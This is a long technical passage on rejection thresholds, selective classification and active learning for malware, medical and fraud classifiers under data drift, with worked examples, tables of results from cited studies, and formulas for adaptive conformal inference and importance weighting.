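A rejection threshold can go out of date just as a classifier can. In the earlier example with unequal costs, a missed malicious app cost 10, a false alarm 1 and a rejection 0.5. The detector therefore accepted apps as harmless if their probability of malware was below 0.05 and rejected those between 0.05 and 0.5. Suppose these probabilities were exact when malware made up 10% of new apps, and its share then rises to 30% while each class looks the same as before. The odds that any given app is malicious rise by a factor of

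$$\frac{0.3/0.7}{0.1/0.9}\approx3.9 .$$

An app scored just under 0.05 used to have odds of about 0.053 of being malicious. Those odds are now about 0.20, a probability of 0.17. The detector still accepts the app as harmless, with an expected loss of 1.7, although rejecting it would incur a loss of only 0.5.

The upper threshold is wrong too. An app scored 0.3 now has a 62% chance of being malware, so labelling it malware has the lowest expected loss, but the detector still sends it to an analyst. The detector should now reject scores between 0.013 and 0.21. With the old thresholds, it accepts risky apps that analysts should check and sends analysts others that it should label malware.

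Developers can correct for pure label shift without retraining, because it changes every app's odds by the same factor. They only need the new share of malware, and labelling 100 randomly chosen apps would give an estimate of 30%, give or take nine percentage points. Other kinds of drift change the odds by different amounts for different apps, so no single factor corrects them.

### Resetting the threshold every month

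A company with a rejection quota can set its threshold from recent uncertainty scores, without labels. Herzog and colleagues tested this with a target of 400 rejections a month, or about 12% of new apps, on the ten detectors that kept getting worse on the Hypercube apps despite 400 new labels a month. At the start of each month, they collected the scores from the previous six months and set the threshold at the 2,400th highest, which would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over that period. Some detectors had more than one confidence score, so there were sixteen combinations of detector and score.

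For comparison, they also set a threshold just once, on the first half of 2022. This fixed threshold rejected an average of only 104 apps a month for the neural network DeepDrebin, but 1,159 a month, or 38% of the stream, for Chen and colleagues' network with the pseudo-loss as its score. The number of new apps fell from about 5,600 a month to 1,700 over the test, which lowers the number of rejections under any fixed threshold. That fall can't explain why one detector rejected far too few apps and the other far too many, so the scores themselves must have drifted.

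Monthly resetting brought the two averages to 333 and 570. Across the sixteen combinations, the median deviation from the target fell from 257 apps a month to 148. Most combinations still rejected slightly too few apps. One likely reason is that the six-month window lags behind the stream. A threshold that selects 400 of 5,000 apps selects only 320 once the monthly total drops to 4,000.

These misses matter less than which apps the detectors rejected. Herzog and colleagues also calculated the results if each detector had rejected exactly its 400 most doubtful apps every month, which is possible only in hindsight. F1 on the accepted apps was 1.8 points lower on average. The main problem is that rejection lowered F1 for nine of the sixteen combinations, and better control of the number of rejections would not have solved it.

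| Detector | Confidence score | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | its own output | 0.435 | 0.436 | 10.3% |
| DeepDrebin | probability | 0.385 | 0.311 | 9.9% |
| DeepDrebin | cross-fold credibility | 0.384 | 0.454 | 11.4% |
| Drebin | distance from boundary | 0.304 | 0.231 | 10.1% |
| Drebin | cross-fold credibility | 0.322 | 0.382 | 9.9% |
| Random forest | probability | 0.378 | 0.247 | 10.9% |
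| Chen and colleagues' network | probability | 0.391 | 0.258 | 10.2% |
| Chen and colleagues' network | pseudo-loss | 0.391 | 0.432 | 16.2% |
| CADE | probability | 0.383 | 0.027 | 23.6% |
| CADE | distance from class centres | 0.383 | 0.425 | 12.7% |

The cross-fold rows use Transcendent's p-values, but with the monthly threshold instead of Transcendent's threshold search on labelled data. The differences were similar with smaller budgets. At 50, 100 and 200 labels and rejections a month, rejection lowered F1 for ten of the sixteen combinations.

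### How rejecting doubtful apps can lower F1

It seems odd that removing the least certain predictions could make the rest worse. The explanation is that F1 ignores harmless apps that the detector classifies correctly. With TP for correct detections, and FP and FN for the two kinds of error, the definition of F1 can be rearranged as

$$\frac{F_1}{1-F_1}=\frac{2\,TP}{FP+FN}.$$

F1 therefore falls whenever rejection removes a larger share of the correct detections than of the errors. Suppose a month has 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, and the detector rejects 60. The table compares two ways of choosing the 60.

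| | No rejection | Mostly borderline alarms rejected | Only "harmless" verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detected | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| False alarms | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Malware missed | 70 | 62 | 55 |
| F1 on accepted apps | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| F1 after analysts' review | – | 0.52 | 0.55 |

In the middle column, a third of the rejected apps are errors, compared with 9% of all apps, so the score identifies errors well. Rejection lowers the error rate on accepted apps from 9% to 7.4%. But F1 drops because the detector rejects half of its correct detections and only 22% of its errors. In the last column, it rejects fewer errors, but F1 rises because it keeps every detection.

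The bottom row assumes that analysts classify all 60 rejected apps correctly. The whole system then improves in both cases, because detections sent to quarantine are not lost. A lower F1 on accepted apps therefore does not prove that rejection did harm, and Herzog and colleagues warn that their figures do not measure detection after review. The figures still matter to a company that acts on accepted verdicts at once and reviews the quarantine slowly or not at all.

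The same formula gives a rough idea of what happened to DeepDrebin. About 30% of its errors were among the 400 apps with the least certain probabilities each month. For F1 to fall from 0.385 to 0.311, the probability threshold must have removed nearly half the correct detections. With cross-fold credibility, 27% of the errors were among the 400 most doubtful apps, but F1 rose to 0.454, which implies that this threshold rejected hardly any detections.

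This difference probably arises because credibility for a malware verdict is based on comparing the app only with earlier malware. If the classifier scored many of those earlier samples as harmless, almost any app it now scores as malware looks typical. A single threshold on credibility then rejects mostly "harmless" verdicts. Within each predicted class, credibility and ordinary probabilities should rank apps similarly, so setting a separate probability threshold for each class would presumably give much of the same benefit, though Herzog and colleagues did not test this. The two versions of DeepDrebin also selected different apps for labelling and trained on those labels, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the score.

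### Errors that look typical

The two results for CADE come from identical predictions, and each score failed in its own way.

The problem with using probabilities was that large groups of apps had the same score, so a threshold could only accept or reject each group as a whole. The monthly number of rejections varied widely. In 31 of the 150 monthly results (30 months in each of five runs), fewer than 20 apps were left after rejection, and Herzog and colleagues excluded those results when calculating the F1 of 0.027.

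CADE's distance score had a more basic problem. It treats an input as doubtful if it is unfamiliar, meaning far from every class centre, but errors on Hypercube occurred mainly at ordinary distances. Among the 1% of apps that the score marked as most typical, the detector misclassified 16.8%, about twice the 8.1% error rate for a random selection. The error rate on accepted apps stayed above 8.1% until coverage reached about 35%, so accepting only the most typical third of apps would have given a higher error rate than accepting a third at random.

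Distance from past data is not a general measure of the chance of error. One plausible reason is that malware resembling harmless apps is close to the harmless centre, while many apps far from the centres are harmless ones that the classifier gets right. A new malware family can still be far from all the centres. The improvement in F1, from 0.383 to 0.425, is misleading because a rejection score can raise F1 just by not rejecting the apps that the classifier flags as malware.

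Other scores had a milder form of the same weakness. Among the 1% of apps with DRMD's highest confidence scores, 13% of verdicts were wrong, compared with 5.5% among the top 10%. A very high confidence threshold would not have protected users from the errors in the top 1%.

The rankings also got worse over time. Herzog and colleagues measured the probability that a random error is ranked as more doubtful than a random correct prediction, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Between the first and last six months of the test, this probability fell from 0.72 to 0.65 for DeepDrebin's probabilities, from 0.74 to 0.62 for DRMD, and from 0.62 to 0.48 for the pseudo-loss. It trended downward for 13 of the 16 combinations, even though every detector received new labels each month. Transcendent's p-values did not slow this decline. With cross-fold credibility, DeepDrebin's figure fell from 0.71 to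 0.61, a larger drop than with plain probabilities.

F1 can rise while the ranking of predictions by uncertainty gets worse, so monitoring F1 alone can miss the problem. On the apps from 2020 and 2021 that Chen and colleagues used, DeepDrebin with 50 labels a month gained 1.8 points of F1 a month, while the chance that an error was ranked as more uncertain than a correct prediction fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

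Rejection worked much better on older Android data. The table shows DeepDrebin's results on four datasets, with 400 labels and a target of 400 rejections a month. The last two columns give the share of errors among the 400 most doubtful apps each month and the share that a random 400 would contain.

| Test apps | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | Errors among the 400 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
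| 2013–2018 | 0.928 | 0.961 | 71% | 12% |
| 2015–2018 | 0.899 | 0.944 | 61% | 15% |
| 2020–2021 | 0.697 | 0.807 | 64% | 37% |
| 2022–2024 (Hypercube) | 0.385 | 0.311 | 30% | 12% |

Rejection helped DeepDrebin on the datasets where the classifier was already fairly accurate, but failed on Hypercube, where users most needed protection. The comparison is not exact, because DeepDrebin was retrained from scratch each month on the first three datasets but continued from its old weights on Hypercube. Rejection can also make a good detector worse. On the 2020–2021 apps, Chen and colleagues' network had the highest F1 of the five methods tested, 0.845, but rejecting its least confident predictions cut F1 to 0.536.

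All of this evidence concerns Android apps described by Drebin's features. It shows that a confidence score that works well in one period may not work in another, but it doesn't show how often that happens elsewhere.

### New hospitals, new reagents and fewer video frames

Medical classifiers face drift when a hospital changes its equipment or when doctors use a model somewhere new. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classification on Camelyon17, a set of cancer-detection images whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. They compared accuracy at each level of coverage with that of a perfect ranking. If a classifier is right on 80% of all inputs, a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy up to 80% coverage and 89% accuracy at 90% coverage.

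Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap between the actual and the perfect curve was wider for images from the new hospital. The gap also widened as they added stronger distortions to ordinary photographs. They conclude that abstaining no longer separates easy inputs from hard ones after such a shift.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the gap also depends on how many errors the classifier makes. With a random ranking at 50% coverage, a classifier that is 95% accurate has a gap of 5 points and one that is 80% accurate has a gap of 20, although both rankings are equally useless. Some of the wider gap at the new hospital could therefore come from lower accuracy alone. Either way, a threshold that kept errors acceptably rare at the old hospital would probably let more through at the new one.

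In a study of leukaemia patients, rejection worked after one kind of change but had almost no effect after another. In *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures*, Legrand, Mimoun and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that predicts whether a patient's cancer has a mutation in the gene NPM1. Doctors need the answer early to choose a treatment, but a molecular test can take weeks. Flow cytometry, which measures the properties of thousands of individual cells, is faster.

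They trained the classifier on 172 patients from 2019 and 2020 at a hospital in Bordeaux and tested it on two other groups. One was 156 patients from 2013 to 2018, whose samples the laboratory had analysed with the same protocol as the training samples. The other was 242 patients whose samples had been analysed with a different protocol and different fluorescent dyes.

The rejection rule ignores the classifier's confidence and measures how far a patient's cells are from the training data. It has four steps:

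1. Fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the cells of all the training patients.
2. Fit a similar distribution to 1,000 cells from the new patient.
3. Estimate the Jeffreys divergence between the two from 256 random points drawn from each.
4. Withhold the prediction if the divergence is above a threshold.

For two distributions with densities $p$ and $q$, the divergence is

$$J(p,q)=\int\bigl(p(z)-q(z)\bigr)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,dz .$$

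It is zero if the distributions are identical. For two bell curves of equal width, it is the square of the distance between their centres in standard deviations. A new dye that shifted a measurement by one standard deviation would therefore add about 1, and a shift of three would add about 9.

Legrand and colleagues chose the threshold on a labelled fifth of the test patients, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times with random splits. Without rejection, the classifier was right for 81% of patients. The rule rejected 31% of all patients. The classifier would have been wrong about 33% of the rejected patients, compared with 13% of the accepted ones.

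Nearly all of the benefit came from the group with different dyes. In that group, the rule accepted about 60% of the correct predictions and only 20% of the wrong ones. Since the classifier was 79% accurate there, this implies that the error rate fell from 21% to about 8% among accepted patients, but that about half of the group received no prediction. In the older group, the rule accepted over 95% of both correct and wrong predictions. The classifier misclassified about 16% of those patients, and almost none of its errors went to a doctor for review.

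This result does not show that rejection fails under gradual drift, because there seems to have been little drift. The earlier patients' cells looked much like those in the training data. The classifier's errors on these patients probably had another cause, such as patients with and without the mutation having similar cells, and a measure of novelty can't identify ambiguous cases. These patients also predated the training data, whereas a deployed classifier has to classify newer patients.

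The good result after the change of dyes probably overstates what a hospital could expect at first, because choosing the threshold required about 80 labelled patients from the two test groups. A laboratory has no such patients on the day it switches to new dyes.

A fixed threshold sometimes keeps the error rate steady when the inputs change. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave an older AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. With up to 18 frames per video, one threshold on the model's stated confidence gave an error rate of about 9% at 64% coverage. With only six frames, the same threshold still gave an error rate of about 9%, but coverage fell to 54%.

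A reject option is supposed to keep the error rate steady by answering fewer questions, which is the pattern seen here. Ortiz considers this a failure because the median confidence stayed at 0.9 when the model had only a third of the frames, but many of the questions may not have needed the missing frames. With about 160 accepted answers, the error rate is uncertain by four or five points in either direction, so the test could easily have missed a moderate rise.

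### A guarantee that uses unlabelled new data

The usual guarantee for a rejection threshold fails under drift, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2020 that a different one is possible even if the inputs change arbitrarily. The learner needs labelled examples from the old stream and unlabelled ones from the new. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend the method to sequences of decisions, such as those of a self-driving car. Applied to a single decision, their version works like this:

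1. From a fixed set of candidate rules, keep all those that classify every old example correctly.
2. Choose any one of them as the classifier.
3. Use the unlabelled new inputs to select a few of the others as validators.
4. Classify a new input only if every validator agrees with the classifier, and otherwise reject it.

The earlier one-feature detector was trained on harmless apps with values from 0 to 4 and malicious apps with values from 6 to 10. The rules "malware above 5" and "malware between 5 and 20" both fit all of these apps but classify an app at 60 differently, so the detector rejects that app as unfamiliar. Rules with boundaries at 4.5 and 5.5 also fit the training apps but classify an app at 5 differently, so the detector rejects that one as ambiguous. All of these rules classify an app at 8 as malware, so the detector labels it malware.

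Few validators are needed because they only have to reveal disagreements that affect the new inputs. Goel and colleagues proved that for any tolerance $\rho$, there is a way to draw at most $\lceil1/\rho\rceil$ validators at random so that any other rule that fits the old data disagrees with the classifier undetected on at most a share $\rho$ of the new inputs, on average. For a tolerance of 5%, 20 validators are enough, however many candidate rules there are.

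The resulting guarantee is that the classifier rarely rejects inputs from the old stream and rarely accepts and misclassifies inputs from the new one. The first condition is needed because a system that rejected every input would meet the second.

The main assumption is that one of the candidate rules gives the correct label for both old and new inputs. This excludes concept shift. In the spam example, the labels of some ordinary messages flipped, but every rule that fitted the old labels still classified those messages as ordinary. The validators would therefore have agreed, and the filter would have accepted its errors. Goel and colleagues also cover cases where the correct rule differs between the old and new data, but the guarantee weakens as the difference grows.

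A second assumption is that the unlabelled inputs come from the same stream the classifier will face. This holds fairly well for a company that collects a month's apps and then classifies the whole batch, but not for one that has to classify each app on arrival, because the unlabelled apps it has are always slightly out of date.

The guarantee also doesn't specify how many new inputs the classifier will label rather than reject. If the new stream has nothing in common with the old one, the only safe choice is to reject all of it. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With a million candidate rules, a 5% chance of failure and a 10% limit on each kind of mistake, the formula from Goel and colleagues requires about 2.1 million labelled old examples and as many unlabelled new ones. These are worst-case figures, so far fewer may be enough in practice, but a neural network can represent vastly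 more than a million rules. The theory is most useful for showing which kinds of drift a classifier could in principle handle without new labels.

### Adjusting the threshold after each error

If labels keep arriving, a system can correct its threshold whatever the kind of drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for this. Ordinary conformal prediction keeps the level $\varepsilon$, which a class's p-value must exceed to enter the set, fixed. The adaptive version changes it after each input:

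$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\gamma\,(\varepsilon-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set for input $t$ left out the correct class and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the target error rate and the starting level are both 0.10, and the step size is 0.05. An app has a p-value of 0.32 for "harmless" and 0.08 for "malware". Only the first is above 0.10, so the set contains only "harmless", which becomes the verdict. If that turns out to be wrong, the level falls by 0.045 to 0.055. If the next app has the same p-values, its set contains both classes, which amounts to a rejection. Each correct set raises the level by 0.005, so nine of them cancel one error. The level is therefore steady when one set in ten is wrong, which is the target rate.

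The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After $T$ inputs, the total change in the level is $\gamma$ times the difference between the expected number of errors, $\varepsilon T$, and the actual number. The level can't drift away indefinitely. Once it is below 0, every set contains all the classes and can't be wrong, so the level rises again. Above 1, every set is empty and therefore wrong, so the level falls. This gives

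$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\varepsilon\right|\le\frac{\max(\varepsilon_1,1-\varepsilon_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The bound holds for any sequence of inputs and labels, including one an attacker chooses, so it also covers concept shift. In the example it equals $19/T$, so after 380 labelled apps the average error rate is within five percentage points of the target.

However, the guarantee covers the average error over the whole sequence, not any particular month, and it counts rejected inputs as successes. If 40% of apps get both classes and are rejected, all the errors fall among the other 60%, so an overall error rate of 10% means that 17% of verdicts are wrong. The guarantee also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. On a stream with 10% malware, a program that called every app harmless would meet a 10% error target exactly. A malware detector would need a separate error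 level for each class, but only about five in every 50 randomly labelled apps would be malicious.

The rule also needs labels soon after each verdict. A company could label a random sample and update the level only on those apps, but at 50 labels a month, collecting 380 would take almost eight months. A larger step size shortens the wait but makes the level less stable. With a step size of 0.1, 200 labels would be enough for the same bound, but a single error would lower the level from 0.10 to 0.01. The detector would then reject far more apps until enough correct sets had raised the level again.

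Labels from quarantined apps can't replace the missing ones. Under the rule, an app whose set contains both classes counts as a success and one whose set is empty counts as an error, whatever label an analyst assigns. Labels are needed only for apps that received a verdict, but with a reject option, analysts don't review those apps.

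## Using rejected inputs as the queue for labelling

A company that quarantines doubtful apps already has analysts examining some of them, and it can retrain its detector on their labels. Herzog and colleagues call rejected inputs natural candidates for retraining, and note that commercial security scanners already hold suspicious files until an analyst has checked them. Rejection and active learning then share the same apps and analysts, which saves effort. However, the apps that most need review are not always the ones that would improve the classifier most, and nobody checks the apps that the detector accepts.

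### One month of the combined loop

Suppose 4,000 new apps arrive in a month and analysts can examine 100 of them.

1. The detector gives a verdict on 3,600 apps and quarantines the 400 it is least sure about.
2. A query rule selects 100 of the quarantined apps. Analysts label them, and their labels become the final verdicts.
3. The developers add the 100 labels to the training set and retrain.
4. The new detector scores the other 300 apps. Those on which it is now confident get a verdict, and the rest stay in quarantine.
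5. The developers run the new detector on recent unlabelled apps and set the threshold so that it would again reject a tenth of them.

The last step is necessary because the new detector's scores may not be comparable with the old one's. The calculation should leave out the 100 newly labelled apps, because the new detector has trained on them.

Without the fourth step, the quarantine would grow by 300 apps a month and hold 3,600 after a year. If each retraining releases 60% of the waiting apps, the backlog levels off at 200. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the apps that wait longest tend to be the hardest to classify. Analysts should also check a few of the released apps, because the classifier may be more confident about them and still be wrong.

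The loop also depends on the analysts being right, because their mistakes become training labels. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether an expert's recent answers were correct and hands over a case only when the expert seems more likely to be right than the classifier. It did better than systems that assume an expert's accuracy is constant, though the experts in these tests were simulated. Such a system can observe an expert's accuracy only on the cases it hands over, and only if someone later verifies the answers.

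### Likely errors and useful labels

A reject option should withhold the verdicts most likely to be wrong, whereas a query rule should select inputs whose labels will improve the classifier's predictions on other inputs. For example, if an app collects location data for advertisers, half of analysts might call it adware and the other half harmless. The detector should reject this app because any verdict would be a guess, but labelling it is useless because the label would be a guess too.

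If the detector is unsure about the 40 near-identical adware copies from the earlier example, it should reject them all, but analysts need to label only one or two before the fourth step can release the others. Conversely, labels for the flipped messages in the spam example would be extremely useful, but those messages never enter quarantine.

Choosing inputs to label only by uncertainty can also make later rejection worse. In *ASPEST*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) found that networks retrained on inputs near the decision boundary became fairly accurate but overconfident, so some errors passed the rejection threshold. Choosing varied inputs avoided the overconfidence but left the networks less accurate.

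ASPEST averages the predictions of five networks, using versions saved at several points in training. People label the inputs with the smallest margin, and the networks train on those labels. The networks then train on pseudo-labels for other inputs where the averaged prediction is at least 90% confident. Using the averaged probabilities as pseudo-labels, rather than single classes, limits overconfidence.

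A network trained on handwritten digits had 99.4% accuracy on them but 24.7% on photographed house numbers. To reach 90% accuracy on the house numbers by rejection alone, it had to reject nearly all the images. Uncertainty sampling with 1,000 labels raised accuracy to 82% without rejection. ASPEST, also with 1,000 labels, reached 90% while leaving about 5% of the 26,000 images to people, including those labelled for training.

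That comparison is between a combined method and labelling or rejection alone. The gain was smaller against other combinations of the two. With 500 labels and a target accuracy of 80%, coverage rose from 32% to 37% on clip art, from 35% to 38% on product reviews, and from 76% to 78% on a table of product data. All these tests involved one abrupt change, with every new input available from the start, so they don't show how well the method works under continuing drift.

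### Why abstaining can save labels

The theory of active learning with abstention explains why some inputs are not worth labelling. Suppose many apps have identical features and 50.1% of them are malicious. Calling them all malware is the better verdict, but it is wrong for 49.9% of them. Finding out which verdict is better, with 95% confidence, would take about 680,000 labels. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.49 for a rejection, rejecting all these apps has a lower expected penalty than either verdict and requires no labels.

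Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, turned this idea into a general result. Let $\varepsilon$ be how much worse the learned classifier may be than the best one available, and let a rejection cost $\tfrac12-\gamma$, slightly less than a random guess. For classifiers that apply a threshold to a single number, the labels needed grow in proportion to

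$$\log^2(1/\varepsilon)\quad\text{with abstention, compared with}\quad 1/\varepsilon^2\quad\text{without it.}$$

Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 therefore takes 100 times as many labels without abstention, but less than twice as many with it. However, the full bound also contains a factor of $1/\gamma^2$, which is 10,000 when the loss for a rejection is 0.49. The theorem describes how the number of labels grows as the accuracy target gets stricter, but does not guarantee that abstention will reduce the number of labels needed at an ordinary budget.

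The algorithm keeps every candidate rule that fits the labels reasonably well and requests labels only where these rules disagree. With two classes, exactly one of two disagreeing rules is right. If both make the same number of errors overall, each is wrong on half of the inputs where they disagree, for an average loss of 0.50 per input. Rejecting one of those inputs gives a loss of 0.49. So when rules with similar error rates disagree often, the algorithm stops requesting labels and rejects the inputs on which they disagree.

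No efficient way to run this algorithm is known in general. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, designed a more practical one. It calculates the range of probabilities that the remaining models give each input, then decides as follows, here with $\gamma=0.1$:

| Range for the probability of malware | Verdict | Request a label? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | reject | no |
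| 0.62 to 0.90 | malware | no |
| 0.30 to 0.65 | that of the best-fitting model | yes |

Unlike the loop above, this algorithm never requests a label for an input it rejects, because it rejects only inputs that there is good reason to think are close to 50/50. A real quarantine also contains unfamiliar apps, for which the range of plausible probabilities might be 0.1 to 0.9, and the algorithm would request labels for those. Analysts should therefore give priority to quarantined apps on which plausible models disagree, and leave unlabelled the apps that all the models put near 50%.

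Zhu and Nowak also proved that ordinary uncertainty sampling can waste labels on inputs whose two classes are equally likely. For any sufficiently large budget of $B$ labels, there are problems where a learner that queries every uncertain input has an excess error of at least order $1/B$, while their algorithm achieves a much smaller one.

These savings depend on comparing the learner with the best classifier that never rejects. They disappear when the comparison is with the best classifier that can reject, because deciding whether an input falls just inside or just outside the rejection band again takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels.

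The main theorems also assume that all inputs and labels come from one fixed distribution, which rules out drift. An extension by Zhu and Nowak lets an adversary choose the inputs, which allows covariate shift but not concept shift.

### Auditing the accepted inputs

In the monthly example, suppose the detector would have misclassified 30% of the 400 rejected apps and misclassifies 5% of the 3,600 accepted ones. If drift doubles the error rate on accepted apps to 10%, wrong verdicts rise from 180 to 360. Analysts who label only rejected apps will not notice, because they have no labels for accepted ones. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a similar selection bias, where labels come from investigators and automatic escalations.

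The remedy is to label some accepted apps at random. Suppose the company uses 20 of its 100 monthly labels on this audit and finds one error. The measured error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 25%. After five months, 5 errors in 100 audited apps would give an interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. With 15 errors in 300, it would be 2.8% to 8.1%. Pooling months gives a more precise average but can hide a recent rise in errors.

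The developers should record the old detector's errors on the audited apps before retraining on them. They can also audit some kinds of app more heavily and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) presents rules for choosing which inputs to label for this purpose. They differ from the rules used for training because a label that improves a classifier is not necessarily the best one for measuring its performance.

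To estimate the error rate for all 4,000 apps, developers can weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. If $e_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that app $i$ is labelled, the estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{i\,\text{labelled}}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose analysts label a random 80 of the 400 rejected apps and find 24 errors there and one in the audit. Each rejected app they label represents 5 apps, and each audited app represents 180. The weighted estimate of the error rate is $(24\times5+1\times180)/4{,}000$, or 7.5%. Without weights it would be 25%. The weighted estimate is still imprecise, because a second error in the audit would raise it to 12%.

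The same weights can correct the training set. Developers multiply each new example's training loss by its weight, so that 80 doubtful apps do not count for more than the 3,600 ordinary ones. If a query rule chooses inputs one at a time, the chances change after every choice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. For the $m$-th of $M$ labels from a pool of $N$ inputs, the weight is

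$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the chance of choosing that input at that point. With random choice every weight is 1. If the first of 100 labels from 4,000 apps goes to an app that was twice as likely to be chosen as under random choice, its weight is about 0.51.

Weights cannot correct for inputs that had no chance of being selected. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate then omits exactly the loss on those inputs. Without the audit, the estimate in the example would be 3% instead of 7.5%. The same problem arises if analysts always choose the 80 highest-scoring apps, so the selection has to be partly random.

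Even correct weights do not always improve training. They helped with simple models such as linear regression, but were ineffective or harmful with neural networks. The explanation, also described in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021), is that choosing difficult examples makes the measured loss too high while overfitting makes it too low, so the two biases partly cancel. For a neural network, it therefore seems safer to use the weights to measure errors, and to use them in training only after testing whether they help.

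### What random checks cost and guarantee

Random checks use up labelling effort that could have caught more malware or fraud. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) tested this on 12 million card transactions over 60 days. Investigators could check 100 alerts a day, and the standard system selected the 100 riskiest transactions. Replacing five of those with random ones made fraud detection significantly worse. This is unsurprising because only about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, so five random ones would include a fraud only about 1% of the time.

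Adding 1,000 random transactions a day to the training set as genuine, without checking them, improved precision among the top 100 alerts by about 6%. Only about two of those 1,000 labels would be wrong. These labels did not depend on the classifier's predictions, unlike the pseudo-labels that failed in malware detection. But they can't be used to measure the classifier's error rate, so they do not replace an audit. The experiment did not account for the value of knowing that rate, and 60 days may be too short for an undetected new type of fraud to do much damage.

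*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies the strict version of the loop, in which the learner sees a label only when it rejects an input. The algorithm discards every candidate rule that it has seen make an error. If any remaining rule would classify an input, the algorithm usually classifies it, but with probability $p$ it rejects the input to see the label.

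Over $T$ inputs, this adds about $pT$ rejections. Like the random queries in the spam example, it is likely to expose any faulty rule before that rule makes many more than $1/p$ errors.

The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses every input and label, so it formally covers concept shift. But it measures extra rejections against the best fixed rule that never makes an error. If the correct label for some inputs flips halfway through, that rule must reject those inputs before and after the change. The algorithm can then reject a great many inputs and still meet the guarantee.

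### Training one policy to classify and reject

In the methods described so far, developers choose the query rule and rejection threshold separately. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single neural network to classify apps and to decide which ones to reject and send for labelling. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards. DRMD was the best of the ten detectors in the Hypercube test described earlier.

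Each app is a separate decision. The state is the app's list of features, and the agent has three actions: call it harmless, call it malware or reject it. The reward for a verdict is

$$R=\pm\tfrac12\max(1,t)\times w,$$

with a plus sign if the verdict is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Here $t$ is the app's age in months relative to the first training app, so newer apps count more. The weight $w$ is about 10 for malware and 1 for harmless apps, because about one app in ten is malicious. If the agent rejects an app, its reward depends on what its preferred verdict would have earned:

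$$R_{\text{reject}}=\begin{cases}-c-10R & \text{if that verdict was right}\\ -c-0.1R & \text{if it was wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a fixed cost per rejection. For a malicious app from month 12, a right verdict earns 60 and a wrong one loses 60. If $c$ is zero, rejecting the app earns 6 if the verdict would have been wrong and loses 600 if it would have been right.

Under this reward, giving the opposite verdict would earn 60 in the first case and lose only 60 in the second, so it always scores higher than rejecting. An agent that maximised the reward perfectly would never reject. The real agent did reject apps, perhaps because rejecting still scores higher than the wrong verdict it was about to give. Its rejections therefore reflect how training happened to go, rather than the optimal trade-off between errors and rejections that Chow's rule gives.

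McFadden and colleagues tested the DRMD agent on apps from 2014 to 2018 and on Hypercube apps from 2021 to 2023, training on the first year of each. They tried two feature sets on each dataset, one with 10,000 Drebin features and one, called Ramda, with 379. They compared DRMD with the best of three ordinary classifiers: Drebin, DeepDrebin and DRMD's own network trained conventionally.

Without new labels or rejection, DRMD's AUT was 0.05 higher on average, ranging from 0.04 lower to 0.10 higher. When the agent could reject apps, its average lead grew to 0.19. Much of that increase came from the ordinary classifiers getting worse. On Hypercube with Ramda features, the best of them had an AUT of 0.34 without rejection and 0.14 when it rejected its 400 least certain apps each month. The likely cause is the loss of borderline alarms described in the previous section.

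McFadden and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time. Weighting malware more heavily raised AUT by 0.07 to 0.22. Adding a reject action with no reward of its own led to no rejections. In the later steps, the apps to be labelled came from the quarantine. Each cell gives the AUT, with the average number of apps rejected per month in brackets.

| Version | Hypercube, Drebin features | Hypercube, Ramda features | 2014–2018, Drebin features | 2014–2018, Ramda features |
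|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection without retraining | 0.67 (53) | 0.54 (630) | 0.61 (242) | 0.55 (592) |
| Retraining on the rejected apps | 0.62 (6) | 0.52 (345) | 0.55 (5) | 0.60 (106) |
| Retraining on only the newest 5,000 labelled apps | 0.63 (8) | 0.67 (947) | 0.59 (7) | 0.66 (460) |
| Fixed budget of 400 labels a month | 0.79 (31) | 0.59 (675) | 0.74 (54) | 0.67 (339) |

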